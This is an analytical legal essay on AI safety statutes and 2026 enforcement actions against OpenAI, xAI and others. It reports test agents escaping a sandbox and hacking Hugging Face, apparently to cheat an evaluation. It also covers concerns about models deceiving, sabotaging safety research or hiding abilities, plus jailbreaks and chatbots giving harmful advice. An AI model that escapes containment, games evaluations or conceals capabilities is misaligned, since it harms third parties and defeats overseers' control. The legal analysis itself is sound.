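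Critics also called "reasonable care" too vague to follow. The Third Circuit had rejected that complaint from Wyndham, but Wyndham allegedly lacked basic protections that the FTC had described for years. No comparable list existed for models in 2024, so a developer's complaint about fair notice would have been stronger.

### SB 53: the company's own promise

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious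 injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons, a crime or cyberattack the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations, reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate before release, and using outsiders to test them. The statute sets no minimum for any of these, and the words "reasonable care" and "appropriate safeguards" no longer appear. The company decides what is adequate and is then legally bound by that decision.

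Suppose one developer promises 500 hours of attacks by outside experts before each release and stops after 400. Another promises to test "as needed" and does 20 hours. Under SB 53, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the first has far better evidence that its safeguards work. The ICO could compare Capita's ambitious response target with its rivals' targets, but SB 53 has no comparison with other developers for the attorney general to enforce.

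SB 53 resembles the FTC's deception cases in that the company sets its own benchmark. The statute goes further by requiring a large developer to publish a framework, so the developer can no longer avoid liability by promising nothing. Competitors, journalists and customers can read the framework, but it is uncertain whether embarrassment is enough to keep the promises demanding. A company may also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so under the text it could apparently weaken a commitment, release a model and tell the public afterwards.

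The legislators also required a report on each new model, summarizing the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million.

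The law does not require audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defend the design as a way of gathering evidence. They argue that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state should trust them to design their own practices and give public bodies the power to verify the results. They also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The law's text mostly supports the objection. For example, the state's emergency office receives summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its own models, but the company writes those summaries.

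SB 53's duties add to those under existing law, and the legislators declared that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care". A person hurt by a misused model can still sue for negligence, and could offer the developer's framework as evidence of what the company thought necessary.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might be able to facilitate significant cyber harm.

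The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. The group argued that a model in that category required special safeguards to keep it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before release.

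OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to its tests and its internal safety advisers, the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

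Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

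The two sides were arguing about what a document meant, so neither had to show whether the safeguards were good enough. In contract law, judges often read an unclear term against the side that drafted it. There is a good reason to do the same here, because a developer that may choose the reading after it has built the model gains by writing vaguely. OpenAI's better argument is that it published its reading along with the model, so nobody was misled. That would help against a charge of making a misleading statement, but less against a charge of not following the framework, for which the statute has no good-faith exception.

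### An intrusion outside the law

In July 2026 two OpenAI models under test escaped a secure environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considered this gap a mistake. SB 1047 had a lower trigger, which included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and a 72-hour deadline.

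OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules would cost newer competitors more than OpenAI, though he thought the protections might still be necessary. At the end of September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Even if nobody was required to report the intrusion, he can ask whether OpenAI followed its published framework.

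### New York: "appropriate safeguards", added and removed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The first version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before releasing a model and barred them from releasing one that would create such a risk. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

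That version also had the clearest rule so far on harm that someone else causes with a model's help. The harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. In a jailbreak case, a court would have considered what the developer could have built. A plaintiff could have pointed to a screening filter that a competitor already used, and the developer could have responded by pointing to the filter's cost and false refusals.

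Hochul signed on condition that the legislature would amend the act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The new article dropped the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the rule on harm by other people. The legislature could instead have met Hochul's objection by making the safeguard duty more specific.

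New York's amended RAISE Act requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects as in California's law. It keeps the first version's 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to California's narrower list of incidents. The attorney general enforces the law, and private people cannot sue under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments also adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

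The amended act applies from 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, to receive their reports, and lets the department write rules. The department has already written detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, including on multi-factor authentication. If it used its new power in the same way, New York could impose more specific duties than California, though a developer would probably argue that a law about publishing frameworks does not authorise rules on how good safeguards must be.

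### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 kept a duty to reduce the risk itself. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with methods that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Article 55 applies the state of the art to the testing, whereas in Article 32 of the GDPR it bears on the protection. Developers must therefore test with good methods, but Article 55 does not specify how well the model must do.

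The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of that gap. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign the chapter agree to adopt safeguards that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and it gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. The safeguards it suggests include filtering the training data, screening inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing the model in stages. It also takes account of how a developer distributes its model, which matters for developers that let anyone download theirs.

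A signatory must test whether its safeguards work as planned and how far someone could get around them. It must generally bring in qualified outside evaluators. It estimates the probability and severity of each main risk, in numbers or words, much as Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer did. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a safety margin, and may not go ahead with a model that fails them.

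Most of this is a process test. "Sufficiently robust" is closer to an outcome test, because a developer could carry out every step and still fail it, but the code sets no attack success rate or number of expert hours. As in California, the developer proposes its own measure of sufficiency, but here a regulator may reject it. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, and the Commission can decide that the criteria were too weak. It could use comparisons like FAR.AI's to make that decision.

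Signing the code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a developer "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Following that standard will create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission would have to show why the developer had still fallen short. Signing the code does not create that presumption. A developer that does not sign has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission has said it may ask such companies for more information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

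A developer that has signed the code and can document that it kept its commitments has a recognised way to show compliance, while other developers must work out their own. Neither has a safe harbour like Ohio's. The Commission can still find that a signatory's safeguards were too easy to get past, because the code includes a commitment to robustness.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, it must take into account the developer's commitments under the code. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025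 comply. The Commission has to hear a developer before fining it, and the developer can go to the CJEU, so an authoritative reading of "sufficiently robust" is probably years away.

The maximum penalties differ far more than the duties do. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue spends $200 million on computing for a model and commits its first violation.

| Law | Maximum penalty |
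|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $20 million, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as first signed | $10 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | about $600 million |

For a company of that size, a $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The amount matters less if a finding of violation also supports private lawsuits or alarms customers, as may happen in California, and more if a developer is deciding whether to delay a release by a month to finish its tests.

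### Laws that forbid the output

Other laws apply to what a model produces. United States federal law bans child sexual abuse images, including computer-made ones that are "indistinguishable from" pictures of a real child. In Britain, it is an offence to make an indecent image of a child that looks like a photograph, whatever the tool. Legality depends on the image itself, so no framework or risk assessment makes it lawful.

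The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That duty has applied since May 2026, and the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A judge can easily check whether a platform met the 48-hour deadline, but the deadline applies only after an image is published. A chatbot that makes the image privately for one user may not count as a platform under the Act.

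Legislators can be this strict because an image can often be judged by looking at it, whereas whether a chemistry answer would help somebody make a weapon depends on whether it is correct and on what the person already knows. False refusals also do little harm, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for a sexual image of a child. Images of adults are harder to judge because the only difference between an acceptable picture and an abusive one may be whether the person agreed, which the model cannot see. A developer that wants to be sure of avoiding images made without consent has to refuse all sexual images of real people.

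The outcome test becomes less strict when the defendant is the developer rather than the user, because liability then depends on the developer's intent and process. Criminal laws on images usually require that the accused knew or intended what they were doing. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This covers the maker of an app that undresses people in photographs, but not the maker of a general image model with a poor filter. The act also protects a developer when another person uses its system in a forbidden way, and when the developer finds a violation through its own adversarial tests or substantially follows NIST's risk guidance for generative AI.

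One reason for caution about making developers strictly liable is that even a very accurate filter will miss some images. If a service makes 50 million images a day and its filter misses one forbidden image per million requests, it produces 50 illegal images daily. Judge Oldham's careful company with three unencrypted drives faced the same problem. A legislature might still accept strict liability for these images because the company profits from the service and the child depicted does not. It would then have to decide whether a company with that filter should pay for each image or stop offering the service.

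Strict bans also make safeguards harder to test. To learn whether a model will produce an illegal image, a tester has to try to make one, and succeeding may be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organisations run such tests lawfully. Any law that forbids an output needs a similar exception, or careful developers will avoid testing for that output.

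### The federal attempt to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might sue to block it.

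A president cannot cancel a state statute by order. Congress can override one by passing a law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it. The executive order called for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would leave state child-safety laws alone. Bans on sexual images of children therefore seem less likely to be overridden than duties to publish frameworks.

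The states have kept legislating regardless. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third to enact a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that required transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise sees a consensus forming around published frameworks. That makes SB 53 a likely model for any federal law, which worries Americans for Responsible Innovation. Other states can now require more than SB 53 does, but a federal version that displaced state laws would prevent this, leaving each developer's own promise as the only standard for its safeguards under these statutes.

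If Congress worded the override to displace only state statutes on the most capable models, an injured person could still ask a jury to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. If the override also covered negligence claims, a developer that had promised little and kept its promise might owe no damages, however easily people got past its safeguards.

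## 2026: enforcement reaches the developers of models

Between June and November 2026, at least eleven American states sued OpenAI over the safety of its models. They relied on consumer-protection, product-liability and nuisance law, most of which predates chatbots, rather than on the new statutes about published frameworks. None of these cases has reached trial, so the states' accounts of what OpenAI did are still allegations.

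### Florida's ten claims

Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) brings ten claims against OpenAI, nine of which also name its chief executive, Sam Altman. The FTC had similarly taken action against the head of Drizly as well as the company.

Two of the ten claims concern what OpenAI told the public. Florida alleges that the company called safety "core to our mission" and advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". It also alleges that OpenAI exaggerated what the chatbot could do, let it present itself as a being with feelings, gave no warning of its dangers, and misled people about how thoroughly it had tested the product. Under Florida's statute, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, which is close to the FTC's definition. A judge could rule on most of these points without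 deciding how good ChatGPT's safeguards had to be.

The allegation about testing is harder to decide, because the judge would need some idea of what counts as adequate testing. Florida says that in 2024 OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to the day before a rival release from Google, and replaced months of testing with one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to the complaint, OpenAI's preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks before each release, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

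The other claims concern the product itself and include unfair practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Across them, Florida names five missing or weak safeguards.

| Safeguard | What Florida alleges about ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Age check | The free version has none, and the paid version asks for an age without verifying it |
| Parental consent | OpenAI does not require it, even for children under 13 |
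| Parental controls | OpenAI added some in September 2025, but they work only if a family links its accounts, and they alert parents only in "limited situations" |
| Warnings | OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might itself suggest self-harm or violence, or that teenagers might become dependent on it |
| Safety testing | GPT-4o got one week |

A judge can easily check the first three, because a service either verifies ages or doesn't. For parental consent, Florida also has a federal standard, a rule that requires online services to get a parent's permission before knowingly collecting personal data from children under 13. Florida argues that breaking this rule is also an unfair practice under state law.

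The complaint is much less specific about how ChatGPT should have answered. Florida lists dangerous answers but does not identify a filter, refusal rule or monitoring system that would have prevented them. To show that the design was defective, Florida argues that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features and listened to its own scientists. Leaving out the harmful features only restates the complaint, and listening to scientists would improve how the company is run without describing a safer chatbot. Florida also retells Adam Raine's death without mentioning the rule change his parents rely on. This omission is surprising, because a safeguard that OpenAI once had and then removed is good evidence that a safer design was possible.

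### Plain questions

Florida's central example is the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which Phoenix Ikner killed two people and injured six. The state alleges that ChatGPT told him when the student union was busiest and, minutes before he opened fire, explained how to operate his handgun. He had also asked how many people he would have to kill to become notorious. Florida says that anyone with a free account can get such advice, and it does not allege a jailbreak.

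If that is true, OpenAI cannot argue that a skilled attacker beat its defences. But many innocent people ask how a handgun works or when a building is busy. A filter that reads one message at a time would have to allow both questions or turn away many students and gun owners. Ikner's questions look dangerous only together, so the case against OpenAI is stronger if it focuses on the failure to monitor whole conversations rather than on single answers. Florida does not make that distinction.

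Florida cites a study in which chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month in 90 per cent of tests, but that figure covers several chatbots and gives no separate rate for ChatGPT. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed advice on drugs, extreme diets or self-injury. Their study is better evidence because it tested the product at issue. Neither study measured how often chatbots refused harmless requests, which a court would need to know before weighing a stricter design.

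How much Florida has to prove depends on the legal theory. For negligence, it has to show that OpenAI was careless. The company's care is no defence under strict liability for a defective product, where one question is whether ChatGPT was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This is a loose outcome test because consumers' expectations of chatbots are still forming. Florida's definition of an unfair practice is also broader than the FTC's, since it includes conduct that is "immoral, unethical, oppressive" or unscrupulous. The state still pleads the federal elements of injury, avoidability and benefit. It adds that "innocent bystanders" cannot avoid the harm either, which anticipates the objection that a stranger hurt with a model's help is not a consumer.

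Florida asks for damages and for penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation. It says tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a judge counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53.

Florida also wants an order that would stop OpenAI from engaging in the practices described in its complaint. The Eleventh Circuit found in the LabMD case that an order in such general terms gives a judge little to enforce. The part on children's data is more specific and lists what OpenAI would have to do, including giving parents written notice and a way to review what the company has collected. State prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement of the suit.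 OpenAI had denied wrongdoing in earlier suits of this kind and said safety was a priority, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

### Eight more states, then Texas

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes.

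Their suits, like Florida's, separate claims about deception from claims about the product. The states say OpenAI led people to believe that ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing while it put profit first, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot urges teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends.

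The missing safeguards are proper testing, protection for minors, and limits on a chatbot's willingness to agree. The limits on agreement are unusual because most safeguards stop a model from answering, while here the states object to the tone of answers on any subject. An attack success rate would not measure that failing.

The states also blame OpenAI for agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that broke into other companies' systems. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $50,000 per violation and adds that the states want OpenAI to delete user data and limit its tests of advanced models.

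OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on suicide and sexual conversations. The Associated Press noted that all the allegations might date from before that release. A state can still collect penalties for what OpenAI did in 2025, but a judge has less reason to order a safeguard that the company has since installed. The states reply that nobody has shown the teen version to be less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said a week before the suits that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

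Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Binoy Kampmark, a commentator, observes in *Defective Products* (2026) that the states are reusing the method they used against social media companies. That method led Meta to agree in August 2026 to pay nearly every state a combined $18 billion and to strengthen protection for children on Facebook and Instagram. It may do little to clarify the law, however. If OpenAI settles on similar terms, the public will get a list of new safeguards but no judge's opinion on whether the old ones were adequate, much as happened with the FTC's settlements after 2002.

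### California and the attack on Hugging Face

California's suit, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, concerns whether OpenAI contained its own models well enough. OpenAI was testing experimental agents when they got out of their sandbox (an isolated environment) and attacked Hugging Face. No customer was using the models, and nobody had written a jailbreak.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". According to the state, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but, California says, deliberately omits or removes them during training and testing.

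Developers have good reason to test models without safeguards, because they cannot find out how well a model hacks if it refuses to try, and they cannot estimate what safeguards achieve without measuring the model without them. But removing the safeguards inside the model leaves only the sandbox and the people watching it. Fifteen state attorneys general had made this point to OpenAI in August. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), writing for the group, said the company had never confirmed that its isolated environment was actually isolated.

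California first argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could act deceptively and destructively to finish a task. The FTC usually argues foresight too, but it relies on other people's warnings, such as those of the security experts who had described the type of attack used on Guess years before it happened. California's use of OpenAI's own warnings makes it harder for the company to say it didn't know, although a general warning about AI and hacking does not prove that it could have predicted this particular escape.

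The state's second allegation is that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the sandbox and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The data-security cases include many similar failures. Ocean Bank did not read its risk scores, Capita took 58 hours to act on an alert, and Drizly learned of its breach from the news. If California proves that OpenAI ignored or missed these signs, the state will have stronger evidence than any general warning.

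California also says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that its public assurances of strict control and constant oversight were therefore misleading. The ICO used Capita's internal response target in much the same way.

California's introduction leaves out the FTC's usual argument about cost. The FTC typically names an inexpensive remedy, such as a free defence against SQL injection. California does not say what a secure sandbox costs or how better monitoring would have affected OpenAI's research. It also cannot cite earlier cases about escaped models, because this appears to be the first.

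The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's press release says "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Either number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, how carefully it counted escapes, and what the agents did once they were out. California alleges that some of them did serious things, including attacking a foreign government's health databases and OpenAI's own systems. In October OpenAI had said that its review found nothing close to the July incident. That is hard to reconcile with California's account, and the state complains that the company has refused to hand over full details.

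OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

### Two old laws

California brings two claims. The first is under its unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and so covers both the alleged carelessness and the alleged false assurances. The second is public nuisance, which lets officials stop an activity that endangers a whole community. Bonta wants the judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

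Courts have disagreed about extending nuisance law to products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. That objection is a problem for Florida's nuisance claim, which is about what ChatGPT tells its users. It is much weaker in the California case because OpenAI was running the agents itself, which is more like a factory leaking chemicals into a river than a shop selling paint.

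Bonta told reporters that he rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). California's legislature had already taken the same view. Since January 2026, a developer sued there over harm caused by an AI system may not argue in its defense that the system acted autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

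Bonta also called the law simple because, in his view, it forbids dangerous activities that lack "proper safeguards". The word "proper" is difficult to apply, and neither of the statutes he sued under defines it.

The August letter had gone further than the lawsuit in one respect. It told OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until the company could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as European data-protection law does. But a letter cannot shift the burden in an American court, and California will have to prove its case.

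### The FTC's demands

Federal action is at an earlier stage. An FTC investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*, Axios).

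Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a summary of the Axios story. The summary also says that the agency plans to make top AI executives testify about their products. The FTC has accused neither company of breaking the law, but the list of documents suggests that it is keeping open both of its usual theories, deception and unfairness. Marketing documents would show what the companies promised, which matters for deception. Records of incidents and safeguards would show what the companies did, which matters for both theories.

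In an unfairness case over escaped agents, the FTC would have to identify which consumers an intrusion into Hugging Face injured or was likely to injure. The data-breach cases did not raise this question, because the people whose card numbers thieves took were plainly consumers. The FTC could more easily bring a case over a broken promise about testing.

### Sexual images made with Grok

A dispute over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed in early 2026 how much depends on which law a regulator can use. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in revealing clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. From a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.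 X first limited the feature to paying users, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Two British regulators opened investigations. On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, began investigating whether X had assessed the risk to users and taken down illegal images quickly. It said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because the Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate more widely, because making such an image means processing someone's personal data. In February it began examining whether Grok had appropriate safeguards built into its design, which is close to asking whether its safeguards were adequate.

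The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission asked whether X had done so before adding Grok's features. This tests the platform's process, so a platform that skipped the assessment could fail even if few people had misused the features.

In the United States, Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. He could make this demand without first assessing how good xAI's filter was, because the images themselves may be illegal.

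Grok's case is also unusually clear on whether a safeguard was feasible. Users typed ordinary requests in public, and X announced a block within about three weeks. As with Capita's repairs, that speed suggests that the company could have added a block before release, though it doesn't show how well the block worked.

### The user's fault

OpenAI argues in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit that Adam broke its terms of use by working around the safety filters. Other developers will probably make the same argument whenever a user types something the terms forbid.

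In product cases, misuse is usually a complete defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Florida has tried to avoid this defence by alleging that ChatGPT was unsafe "when used as intended or in a manner reasonably foreseen" by OpenAI, and that the company also had to warn about unintended uses. Developers would have difficulty arguing that jailbreaks are unforeseeable, because they build filters to stop them and pay testers to attempt them. A term of use that forbids bypassing a filter is also evidence that the developer expected people to try.

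Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what a company pays. In California a jury divides responsibility, so if a family's loss is $10 million and the jury holds the user 40 per cent responsible, the family recovers $6 million. In Florida, someone more than half responsible for their own injury generally recovers nothing. A jury would probably blame a distressed 16-year-old less than an adult who spent weeks on a jailbreak, and would have to consider how the developer's product had responded to the user before the injury.

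The terms of use do not bind outsiders in this way. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her husband had no part in Ikner's conversations, and nothing Ikner agreed to can bind her. OpenAI can argue that Ikner's crime, not ChatGPT, caused the death, but that again raises the question of whether the crime was foreseeable. The states are in a similar position because they are enforcing public law and did not agree to the terms.

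Judges have said little about this so far. Dozens of private suits are pending against OpenAI, but the San Francisco cases were still at an early stage in August, so the court there had not yet heard the misuse defence.

The most useful ruling comes from the Character.AI case in Orlando, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also allowed a claim under the Florida consumer statute that the state now invokes against OpenAI. She took the family's allegations as true for the ruling, and the companies settled in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the safeguards were adequate.

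Her distinction helps explain why the states stress age checks, parental alerts and over-agreeable design, which are all product features. A claim that ChatGPT should not have explained how a handgun works is much closer to a complaint about ideas, and OpenAI could raise free speech as a defense as well as misuse.

### No standard, and no warning

A developer can also argue that nobody had told it what adequate safeguards were. This defence is stronger for OpenAI than it was for Wyndham when the question is how a model should have answered.

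This argument is weak against the rest of the states' case. A company needs no official standard to know that it should not exaggerate its testing, and the federal rule on children's data has been in force since 2000. The states probably plead deception and age checks in such detail because their case is strongest where the standard comes from outside the law of model safeguards.

OpenAI has made two arguments from industry custom. On teenagers, it says that its protections lead the industry. On escaped agents, it says that every major laboratory has the same problem. The first is decent evidence of care if the protections work. The second is weaker because, under *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry can be careless. It would be a good defence if OpenAI showed that no laboratory had found a way to contain such agents, but California could then ask why OpenAI was running the tests at all.

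The states use OpenAI's own statements to argue that it foresaw the harm. Florida cites the company's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model, given unsafe input, might produce content such as "advice on committing crimes". This is specific and damaging because Florida says Ikner got advice on a crime. The state also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that remark has no bearing on whether a chatbot would help a student plan a shooting.

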